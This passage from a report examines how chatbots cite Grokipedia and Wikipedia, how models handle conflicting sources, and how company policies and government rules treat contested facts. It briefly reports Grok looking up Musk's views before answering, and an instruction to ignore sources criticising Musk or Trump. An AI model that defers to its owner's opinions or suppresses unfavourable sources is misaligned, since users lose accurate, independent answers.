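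Grokipedia can get into live answers most easily on obscure subjects. To use invented figures, suppose a system reads 20 pages before it answers. If 5,000 pages discuss the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Grokipedia's article has to outrank nearly all of them to be among the 20. If only 12 pages discuss who owns a particular Iranian foundation, the system will read all 12, including Grokipedia's, even if it ranks last. Grokipedia has six million machine-written articles, so it covers a great many such subjects. Its pages are free to read and often long, so they may well contain the exact detail needed to answer a narrow question. The Pravda network probably benefited from the same shortage of pages.

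### The Guardian's test

In January 2026 the Guardian asked GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, just over a dozen questions, and ChatGPT cited Grokipedia nine times. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers* lists some of the subjects, including Iran's political institutions, its Basij paramilitary force and the ownership of influential foundations. ChatGPT made stronger allegations than Wikipedia does about the Iranian telecoms company MTN-Irancell's links to the state. It also repeated claims, described by the Guardian as already discredited, about Sir Richard Evans, the historian who testified against the Holocaust denier David Irving.

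ChatGPT did not cite Grokipedia on the HIV/AIDS epidemic or the Capitol attack, subjects on which critics had already accused the site of misleading readers. Many other pages cover both subjects, which fits the explanation that ChatGPT cites Grokipedia on obscure subjects because few other pages cover them.

The newspaper presumably chose subjects on which it expected to find Grokipedia, so the citation rate in ordinary use is likely to be much lower than nine in so few questions. The MTN-Irancell answer is weaker evidence of error than the one about Evans, because a claim that goes further than Wikipedia's can still be true. Someone would have to check the company's ownership records to find out.

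Many outlets repeated the story, which could make it look better confirmed than it was. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* retells the Guardian's results. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* adds some evidence, because its reporter asked ChatGPT similar questions and also got answers that cited Grokipedia. It also mentions social media users who had seen Anthropic's Claude do the same. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports instead that the answers clearly came from Grokipedia but did not list it as a source. This is probably a misunderstanding, since the Guardian was counting citations. However, a model can use a page without linking to it, and a count of citations would miss that.

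### How often chatbots cite each encyclopedia

The larger counts come from companies that sell tools for tracking how often chatbots mention a client's website. These companies gain if AI citations seem important, although they have no obvious reason to favour one encyclopedia over another. They don't have the chatbots' logs, so they send in large sets of prompts, often based on popular web searches, and the results depend on which prompts they choose.

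beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reprints figures that Ahrefs gave The Verge in late January 2026 for 13.6 million ChatGPT prompts. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 responses (1.9%) and English Wikipedia in 2.9 million (21%). The Grokipedia citations went to about 95,000 different pages, an average of fewer than three responses per page, as we would expect if ChatGPT mostly cites the site on many minor subjects. Jim Yu, head of the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that Google's AI Overviews usually cited Grokipedia as one of several supporting sources, whereas ChatGPT often listed it among the first.

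In March, *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), also from Ahrefs, reported 24.9 million citations of Wikipedia and 356,200 of Grokipedia across several AI products, a ratio of 70 to one. The ratio in the earlier ChatGPT figures was 11 to one. Much of the difference must come from Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews, which supplied most of Wikipedia's citations. AI Overviews closely follow Google's ordinary results, where Wikipedia's average position was about 12th and Grokipedia's about 41st.

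Law also estimated that Wikipedia got 1,615 times as many page views from web searches as Grokipedia did. If both estimates are right, Grokipedia had about 23 times as many AI citations per page view from search as Wikipedia. People who judge Grokipedia's influence by its readership will therefore underestimate it.

#### The decline in 2026

Grokipedia's citations had already started to fall by then. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* quotes Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, another tracking company, who saw ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all recommend the site less from late January or early February, just as it became less visible in Google's results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) reports a further drop in April, and an update on 3 August says the drops were continuing.

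Peec AI's *google rankings affect ai visibility* attributes this to ChatGPT's extensive use of Google Search, which makes a site harder for ChatGPT to find when Google demotes it. *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, a small study by lilyraynyc, is consistent with this explanation. It followed 11 sections of websites that Google had demoted in January 2026, and all 11 also lost AI citations, by an average of 22.5%. But the study included only demoted sections, so a general fall in citations over the same weeks could have produced a similar result. In Grokipedia's case, OpenAI may also have reacted to the bad publicity.

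Google's rankings can't explain every change in ChatGPT's citations. *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers had fallen by up to 90% although their Google rankings were stable. Reddit's citations in ChatGPT dropped sharply in August, and *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026) found that the usual explanation didn't fully account for it. Semrush checked more than 230,000 prompts over 13 weeks and found that Reddit and Wikipedia both lost a significant share of ChatGPT's citations one September but remained its two most-cited sites.

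The newest figures for Wikipedia are from Ong (2026), *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, a page that an AI agent at Ahrefs updates every month. Wikipedia is first, with 10.1% of citations to the top 50 sites in answers to American queries, so its share of all citations must be lower. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* put it at 13.15% of all ChatGPT's American citations in January and February, just ahead of Reddit at 11.97%. Wikipedia's share may have fallen during the year, but the two companies use different prompts. Southern's October data would fit a fall, since government health sites, research sites and regulators had moved up ChatGPT's rankings while explanatory sites had moved down.

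Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for Grokipedia since its updates resumed in September. A developer can make one by sending a fixed set of questions every month and recording the links in the answers. The set has to be large because, if the true rate is 1.9%, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and 5,000 give about 0.4.

### Who maintains Wikipedia

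A user who gets Wikipedia's information from a chatbot has less reason to visit the site. In October 2025, after improving how it filters out bots, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human page views had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, and the popularity of social video, so AI probably caused only part of the decline. People who never open an article can't notice a mistake in it or see an appeal for donations, and they are less likely to become editors.

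The Foundation also earns money from AI companies through Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that delivers articles and updates faster and more reliably than the free downloads. Google was an early customer, and in January 2026 the Foundation announced that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity were also customers. They are paying for delivery, since the licence already lets anyone use the text for free. The fees help run the servers, but they don't go to the volunteers who write and check the articles, and money alone won't replace editors who leave.

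Developers who rely on Wikipedia have a practical reason to make its links easy to see. Some readers who follow them will correct pages that the chatbot will use again. Readers couldn't correct Grokipedia's pages for most of the summer of 2026, when its suggestion queue was frozen.

### What models do with conflicting documents

Search results on a disputed subject often disagree, and a model's answer can change a great deal depending on which documents it uses. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this with articles from state media (news outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences). They asked four models 720 questions about the disputed territories in BorderLines, in English and in the claimants' languages.

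In one setting, the model received articles only from the country whose language the question was in, so a question about Crimea in Russian retrieved only Russian outlets. In another, it received articles from a pool of all the claimants' media. Li and colleagues ran both settings twice, once with the outlets' English articles, which are mostly for foreign readers, and once with articles in the countries' own languages.

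When the articles came from only one country, the answers moved towards that country's claims, and English articles had the strongest effect. They raised the geopolitical bias of Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R above 100%, meaning that the two models agreed with Wikipedia's list more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the other claimants' languages. The English articles may be more slanted, or the models may be more easily swayed by English text, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations. For every model, pooling the claimants' media gave less bias and more consistent answers than using one country's media. A developer should therefore make sure that a search on a territorial dispute returns pages from each side, whatever language the user writes in.

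State media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in eight of 16 combinations of model and setting, and raised it in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles raised agreement in seven of eight. But a model that has just read Wikipedia will agree with it more, so the comparison doesn't show which answers were true. The models are also old (the others were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), and Li and colleagues leave newer ones to later work.

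Their survey of web crawls suggests that one-sided search results could be common in some languages. State media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, compared with well under 1% of the English ones. Even among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the last steep part of that rise to independent broadcasters blocking crawlers. If those broadcasters also block chatbots' search tools, the governments' own versions will be easier to retrieve.

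#### Different conflicts need different answers

Documents can disagree for several reasons, and a model that treats every disagreement the same way will get some answers wrong. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) sorts sets of retrieved documents into five kinds, using a scheme from an earlier paper, *DRAGged into Conflicts*. Roughly, each kind calls for a different answer.

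- If the documents agree, the model should simply answer.
- If they contain different pieces of the answer, it should combine them.
- If they report different opinions or research results, it should describe the disagreement.
- If some are out of date, it should use the newer information.
- If some contain misinformation, it should reject the false claim.

Rival encyclopedias can differ because they describe the same events differently or because one is out of date. Grokipedia calls the events at the Capitol a "riot", while Wikipedia calls them an "attack". Grokipedia's SpaceX article was out of date during the freeze, and a model that treated it as a second opinion would have reported a debate that didn't exist.

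Mishra and colleagues tested four fairly small models on 736 sets of documents, 128 of which did not contain enough evidence for any answer. They scored refusals on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed refusals and needless ones. Without extra training, no model scored above 0.429, even with a prompt of almost 2,000 words that explained the scheme. The researchers then trained each model to judge every document and name the kind of conflict before answering or refusing. After training, every model scored at least 0.826, even with a 40-word prompt.

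With the short prompt, the training also raised the share of claims backed by a cited document from at most 11% to between 86% and 88%. Part of that gain may come from learning to add citations, which the 40-word prompt barely explains. The larger finding is probably sound for models of this size, since the researchers could compare refusals with the correct decisions without an AI judge. Current leading models may need less help.

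#### Whether search assistants notice a conflict

A chatbot can base a correct answer on poor evidence. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed Tencent's automatic check for correctness. The researchers asked up to six questions about each answer and stopped at the first failure.

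1. Does the main claim cite a real, relevant page?
2. Do at least two of the cited pages support it?
3. Do those pages trace back to at least two independent origins?
4. If the retrieved pages conflict, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. Does the answer attribute each side to its sources or, if there is no conflict, avoid claiming too much?
6. If there is a conflict, does the answer weigh the sources by authority, date and internal consistency?

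Only 85 of the 256 answers passed every question that applied to them. Another 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that shared one origin, and 32 (12.5%) ignored a conflict in the pages the assistant had found. The 12.5% is a minimum, because the audit didn't check for conflicts in the 112 answers that had already failed one of the first three questions. Of the 144 answers it did check, 22% ignored a conflict.

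Training can improve this. Zhao and colleagues built a small grading model that gave the right verdict on 83.9% of 1,160 test cases, then used its grades to train another small model to write better answers from the same retrieved pages. The share of answers that passed the first four questions rose from 19.1% to 40.2%, according to a separate AI judge. The training didn't change the search, so if the search returns ten copies of one page, the model still has only one independent source to cite.

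If a model detects a conflict, counting the pages on each side is a bad way to resolve it, because a false story can have more copies than its correction. In *CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a model scores each piece of evidence for how directly it addresses the claim, whether the names, dates and places match, how reliable it is and how much information it adds. The program averages each piece's four scores, adds up the averages on each side and picks the side with the larger total, then makes further checks.

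On posts from X where users had written conflicting Community Notes, the method was 86.0% accurate, but about 81% of the posts were labeled "refuted", so a program that always gave that verdict would do nearly as well. Averaged over the two labels, the method's accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the scores also only partly solves the problem of copies. Five copies of a respectable-looking article that score 0.6 each total 3.0, which outweighs the 2.7 total of three independent reports that score 0.9 each, so a developer should group the copies before scoring anything.

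### Ways to handle a rival encyclopedia

When the Guardian asked about Grokipedia, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints", filters out links associated with severe harms, and shows users which sources informed an answer. This reply is a good argument against letting Wikipedia's editors decide what a chatbot may read, but a weaker defence of the citations the Guardian found. Who controls an Iranian telecoms company is a question of fact rather than viewpoint, and a filter for severe harms is unlikely to catch a false statement about a historian. A broad range of websites may also provide very little independent evidence if many copied the same article.

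Developers have several options between citing a rival work freely and never citing it.

| Option | What it prevents | What it wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Block the site | All direct citations of it | Its accurate articles, and answers to users who ask what it says |
| Rank it lower | Citations where enough better pages exist | Some details that only its article contains |
| Label it | Readers mistaking it for a work with human editors | Nothing, though readers may distrust accurate articles |
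| Require a second independent source | Claims that rest on one page and its copies | True facts that only one source has published |
| Check its last update | Stale answers to questions whose answers change | Old pages that are still correct |

Blocking Grokipedia is the most reliable way to prevent direct citations of it, but, as with training text, copies on other sites remain available. The model also loses access to obscure details that Grokipedia has and Wikipedia lacks. The developer can limit this loss by letting the model open the site when a user asks about it by name. A block is easier to defend if it follows a published rule that applies to every reference work. For example, a rule against works that have processed no corrections for a month would have excluded Grokipedia from late May until its updates resumed in late September, regardless of its politics.

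Ranking a site lower works worst on obscure subjects, where systems most often use a rival reference work. In the earlier example of the Iranian foundation, a system that reads up to 20 pages would still read Grokipedia's if it moved from fifth to last among 12. The developer would also need to set a minimum standard for the pages the system reads, even if this sometimes leaves too little to answer the question.

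Labels are easy to add and should be shown to both the model and the reader. A label such as "Written by AI, text last changed in April" could prompt the model to search for a newer source. But a label beside a link helps only readers who look at the links, and none of these studies measured how many do.

A second independent source would be the best protection against a claim like the one about MTN-Irancell. Wikipedia often can't be that source for Grokipedia, which copied so much of it. If the developer required two sources for everything, many correct answers would also need another search or be rejected. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, 112 of the 256 answers (44%) passed the correctness check without citing two independent sources. Another search would have found a second source for some of them, but others probably concerned facts that only one source had published. A primary document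 should be enough by itself for a fact it establishes, such as a company's filing for the date of its own share sale.

Checking the date of the last update would have caught the SpaceX error. The developer should check the whole site as well as the page, because it is normal for one article to go unchanged but not for six million. DiResta and Robertson cite a Similarweb estimate that Grokipedia received 6.7 million visits in June 2026, two months into the freeze, so developers could not have spotted the problem from its traffic. The check matters for questions about office-holders, prices or whether someone is alive, but hardly at all for questions about a medieval battle. A recent date doesn't prove that an article is accurate, since a program can rewrite an article without checking it and a seeding campaign consists mostly of new pages.

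Most developers should probably rank machine-written encyclopedias below primary documents and human-edited works, and label any machine-written ones they cite. They can limit the two-source rule to claims on which reference works differ or that could damage someone's reputation, and the date check to facts that change. They should test this setup every month on obscure questions like the Guardian's, because a change in Google's rankings can alter what the chatbot reads even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

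## What developers' and governments' rules say about contested facts

Written rules limit which sources an AI developer can use and how its models can answer. Developers write some of these rules themselves, and governments set others as conditions of a contract or of permission to operate in a country. Most require accuracy and fairness on disputed subjects, but few explain how to find out which side is right about the facts.

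### The companies' own rules

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core idea of the 2025 edition's section on objectivity: "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". This is very close to Wikipedia's neutrality policy. But OpenAI has published no counterpart to Wikipedia's list of source ratings, so its models have to judge reliability from what they learned in training, some of it from Wikipedia.

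OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that users and developers can override the Model Spec's defaults but not its safety rules. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change, whereas a model may adjust its tone on a hint. A user can therefore ask for the Russian government's account of Crimea, and the request stays visible in the conversation. A company that builds a product on OpenAI's models can apparently give the same instruction, and its customers might never see it. For ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts.

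Anthropic released a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it directly in training (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), one of the constitution's principles is to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigour. The September version of Claude's system prompt, or standing instructions, has more detailed rules (Anthropic, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). If a user asks for a defence of a political or empirical position, Claude should give the best case its defenders would make, present it as theirs, and end with opposing views or factual disputes. Claude should be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics, and may decline to give a one-word answer about them.

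These instructions suit questions such as whether a country should admit more immigrants. They are less helpful for questions such as how many people died in a massacre, because they don't explain how to distinguish a dispute with two defensible sides from one in which somebody is wrong.

Anthropic does name sources for a few practical subjects. The prompt refers people who ask about taking illegal drugs to three harm-reduction websites, one of which, PsychonautWiki, is a reference work. For the 2026 midterm elections, Anthropic planned a banner to send users with questions about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. Anthropic names no encyclopedia for history or politics, where choosing one would cause far more argument.

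Anthropic has also settled individual facts by writing them into the prompt. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and gave the date of his inauguration, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed the statement from the prompt for the next version, which had more recent training data. A harder case arose in June 2026, when Anthropic suspended access to two of its models for over two weeks to comply with US export controls. In the Claude Opus 5 prompt that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic gives the dates and asks Claude to describe the events fairly, without personal opinions, and to look for newer information if it can search. But the passage links only to Anthropic's own statement, and Anthropic was a party to the events. Anthropic could easily improve the passage by adding a link to the Commerce Department's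 account.

xAI has gone further than the others in ranking sources. In July 2025 it told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. On controversial subjects, Grok was also supposed to search for sources that represented every party. The first instruction is defensible if it covers only opinions, since a columnist's view is poor evidence for a fact. But reporting and opinion often appear in the same article, and a model could easily discount both.

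The Decoder reported that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views before answering questions on abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. xAI then added a line to the prompt, which Willison reproduces, requiring Grok to base its answers on its independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

An instruction about tone can also change a factual answer. By 6 July 2025, xAI had told Grok to be "politically incorrect". When the New York Times next asked which side committed more political violence, Grok replied that the left had committed more since 2016. Musk had complained about an earlier answer on this subject, but nobody is known to have given Grok new evidence before its answer changed. The Times found that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right, though it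 still leaned left on abortion and discrimination (The Decoder summarises the tests).

Publishing the prompts makes such changes easier to catch. Because Grok's prompt was public, users spotted the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a senior xAI engineer blamed the change on an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI. But a prompt covers only part of a model's behaviour, and companies replace prompts often. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, is dated 9 November. An auditor should save a copy of the prompt with any test results.

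Google's guidelines for its Gemini app rely more on expert consensus. They bar medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus and could cause serious harm. On political subjects, Google aims for a balanced account of several views. Consensus is a good guide where recognised experts have studied the question, but there is no such body of experts on who owns an Iranian foundation.

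| Company | Approach to disputed subjects | Sources named or ranked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Significant viewpoints from reliable sources | No general ranking |
| Anthropic | Equal depth for different political views, and caution about opinions | Named websites for drug safety and US voting |
| xAI, in July 2025 | Sources from all parties, and independent analysis | Viewpoints from the media presumed biased |
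| Google | Balance on politics, consensus on medicine | No general ranking |

### What the companies' bias tests count as correct

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, with five questions on each that range from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in wording. On immigration, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most conservative one begins by stating that the country is being invaded. Another OpenAI model reads each answer and scores it from 0 (no bias) to 1, looking for five faults:

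- dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without a good reason.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal prompts produced more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and one of the models tested, so its grading may have missed faults in its own style of answer.

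OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on nonpolitical topics such as recipes and spreadsheets. If, hypothetically, 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

None of the five faults is a factual error. OpenAI also left web search out of the test because separate systems choose the sources. ChatGPT's citations of Grokipedia on Iranian companies, which the Guardian found three months later, would therefore not have affected the score.

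Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposite political positions. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. In the first results, from November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66% (Roytburg, 2025, *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*). By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

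Grok 4's high score in Anthropic's test does not necessarily conflict with the New York Times's finding, four months earlier, that its answers were moving right. Anthropic and the Times measured different things. A model can write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when a user asks it a direct question. xAI may also have changed the model or its instructions between the two tests.

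Suppose such a test asks for two essays, one arguing that Crimea legally belongs to Ukraine and the other that it belongs to Russia. In 2014 the UN General Assembly declared the referendum on joining Russia invalid, by 100 votes to 11. A model that misstated this vote in both essays could still get full marks for treating the two sides equally. If it gave the correct vote and warned in the pro-Russian essay that most governments reject the essay's conclusion, it could lose marks for adding a caveat to only one side. A careful grader might allow for this, but would have to know the facts already, because the test doesn't supply them.

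Researchers at Stanford instead judge models by whether users perceive a slant. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, and that a small change to the prompt could produce answers that more users trusted. Users' perceptions are useful evidence about tone, and they don't depend on a company grading itself. But they could be misleading on contested facts, because people who believe a false claim may see an accurate answer as slanted.

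OpenAI also grades its models on whether they follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 prompts and had GPT-5 Thinking rate each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores measure consistency with OpenAI's own document, which is sensible for OpenAI to check, but they don't measure whether the document's rule about reliable sources leads to true answers.

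It is reasonable to test tone and accuracy separately, but a 95% score for even-handedness does not show that a model handles disputed facts well. A developer can test both by writing paired prompts about the same contested facts, then having one grader compare how the model treats the two sides and another check its facts against primary evidence.

### Executive Order 14319 and the federal memo

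On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It covers language models that federal agencies buy, but doesn't regulate what companies sell to anyone else. In December the budget office issued instructions to agencies in memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which sets out two principles from the order.

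The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars models from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into models unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

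The duty to acknowledge uncertainty depends heavily on which sources count as "reliable". If Wikipedia and Grokipedia disagree about a politician's record and both are reliable, the model must tell the user about the disagreement. If only Wikipedia is reliable, the model can give Wikipedia's answer alone, because no reliable sources conflict. The memo doesn't define "reliable" or name any reference work, so a vendor can't tell from the text which answer complies.

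#### What vendors must disclose

Every vendor must supply four things:

1. an acceptable use policy
2. a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer built and tested the product)
3. guidance for users
4. a way to report answers that break the principles.

If the intended use calls for it, agencies may also request bias test results, a description of training steps that affect factual accuracy, and the system prompts that govern how a model responds when reliable information conflicts. They can also ask about features that make the model cite its sources. The memo advises them to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

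An agency that cares about contested facts should use these optional requests. A standard model card may not show which encyclopedias a developer trained on or how much its factuality benchmarks depend on Wikipedia. The memo doesn't explicitly list either item, but both seem to fit within a request about steps that affect factual accuracy.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. New contracts must include the principles, but agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

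#### Arguments for and against

The order's supporters can fairly point to an example it cites, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders. A government that buys software to summarise documents is entitled to refuse a product that alters facts in this way. The rules are also fairly light, since most of the documents they require already exist.

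Critics reply that the order itself isn't neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to reliable AI and names no comparable fault on the right. Vendors might reasonably conclude that they should worry more about left-wing slant than right-wing slant.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) supports neutral AI in government but considers the White House memo too weak to deliver it. Vendors test their own products and receive complaints about them, and the memo requires no independent evaluation. Hickok's organisation was part of a coalition that complained to the budget office about Grok, citing its claims of "white genocide" in South Africa and responses that appeared to cast doubt on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. Agencies continued to expand their use of Grok. xAI's 18-month contract, signed in September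 2025 at 42 cents per agency, should run until about March 2027.

Hickok is right that the memo relies too much on vendors, but she goes too far in claiming that language models have no mechanism for determining what is factual. A model with a search tool can compare documents, and Mishra and colleagues trained small models to detect when documents conflict. Such a model still needs a standard for deciding which documents to rely on.

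#### The Energy Department's version

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns the memo into contract terms. The letter covers purchases in which AI is a predominant function, and the contract clause also binds subcontractors. For now it excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department says it excluded them because the rules are difficult to apply to research.

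The letter and the contract clause each change the wording of the truth-seeking principle. The letter's list of definitions leaves out the word "reliable" and requires models to acknowledge uncertainty where "information" is incomplete or contradictory. Read literally, this would require a model to report a disagreement even if one of the sources was worthless. The contract clause's definition omits the duty to acknowledge uncertainty and requires only "factual, grounded, and accurate outputs with documented limitations". A contractor must document the subjects on which the system is less reliable, but the definition doesn't require the system to tell a user that two sources conflict on the question at hand.

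The clause sets a stricter neutrality rule than the executive order. The order forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments, and the clause also requires that a system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. Almost any accurate answer on a contested fact disfavours somebody's viewpoint. For example, a model that consistently attributes the Katyn massacre to the Soviet secret police disfavours the view that the Germans did it. Presumably no official would object to that answer, but the text makes no exception for facts, so a contractor has to rely on the official's good sense.

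Contractors must use "curated data sources" and "appropriate benchmarks", but the clause defines neither term. A high score on a benchmark that depends on Wikipedia might therefore count as evidence of truthfulness. Contractors must also test for ideological bias on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which makes it unclear who writes the questions. They must recheck the system every year and give advance notice of changes to training data that are likely to affect factuality or neutrality. Adding a rival encyclopedia could well qualify.

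If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a correction plan. If the contractor doesn't fix the problem in time, the government can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

#### Who decides what is reliable

In practice, the vendor decides first, by choosing its training text, search results and tests. The agency can then reject the result. Under the memo, no outside body settles disagreements between them, though a contractor could presumably challenge a termination through the usual legal channels.

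Government agencies can take a side in a factual dispute. Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that vaccines do not cause autism. It then changed the page to describe that statement as not evidence-based. Large studies in several countries have found no link, and medical organisations such as the American Academy of Pediatrics objected to the change. A vendor supplying a model to the government would have had to change the model's answer if it treated the CDC as its reference work, and would have contradicted its customer's website if it followed the medical consensus.

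The memo would be more useful if it required agencies to publish the factual questions they test and the evidence for each expected answer. Vendors and the public could then challenge a bad expected answer before any vendor lost a contract over it. Some vendors could train on the published questions, so agencies would need to keep a second set private.

### Congress and Wikipedia

Members of Congress have also put pressure on Wikipedia, which many AI systems use as a source. In August 2025 two Republicans on the House Oversight Committee, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation about organised attempts to bias Wikipedia's articles. They were concerned about coverage of Israel, and about pro-Russian messages in material that AI companies use to train chatbots. They asked for records of how the Foundation had responded, and for identifying details, including names and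 IP addresses, of editors whom Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee had disciplined.

In October Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, sent the Foundation his own letter about ideological bias. He asked about the Foundation's role in editorial policy and about the ratings of news outlets, which Sanger had attacked days earlier.

The concern about AI has some basis. Rozado's 2024 report for the Manhattan Institute found that some of the political associations in Wikipedia's wording also appeared in an OpenAI language model. That doesn't prove the model learned them from Wikipedia, because newspapers and other websites may use the same wording. The concern about foreign manipulation is also reasonable, since a chatbot can spread a false statement from a little-read article to many more people.

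The request for editors' names is much harder to defend. Volunteers who know that a congressional committee may obtain their names have a good reason to avoid editing articles about Israel or American politics, which would leave those articles to the most determined partisans. The committee could have investigated foreign campaigns using the Foundation's findings with the names removed. Supporters of the request can argue that anonymity hides conflicts of interest from the public.

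The Foundation told reporters that it was reviewing the House request and welcomed the chance to answer the committee's questions. After Cruz's letter, a Foundation lawyer said the senator seemed to misunderstand how Wikipedia works. The Foundation has long said that volunteers decide what the articles contain. Neither letter seems to have led to published findings or legislation so far.

### China's official answers

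China regulates the output of AI services offered to the public, not only those the government buys. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. An earlier draft would also have required all generated content to be true and accurate. The final version kept the political requirements but requires providers only to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, which is more realistic because no developer can guarantee that a model is always right.

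A technical standard from February 2024 turned these requirements into a test. Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and at least 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of at most 5%. The second group has to include questions about China's political system, history and territory, so a model can't pass by refusing every sensitive question. The standard also bars providers from using a source of training text if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful, and it counts violations of core socialist values as harmful. A national standard with broadly similar tests took effect in November 2025.

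The Chinese government defends its rules as a way to protect social stability and national security while letting the industry grow. The rules also give developers more certainty than the American memo does, because a Chinese company knows whose account it must follow. But that account can be wrong, and nobody in the process is allowed to correct it. A chatbot that declines to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 can pass the test, while one that describes them accurately risks failing.

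These requirements can also affect users outside China, because a company elsewhere may build its product on a Chinese developer's model that retains some of its trained refusals and answers. The American memo partly addresses this by allowing agencies to ask vendors about training done abroad and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. The vendor may not know, so the agency should also ask the original model and the vendor's version the same questions about Taiwan, Xinjiang and 1989, in English and Chinese.

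## Deciding what a model should say about a contested fact

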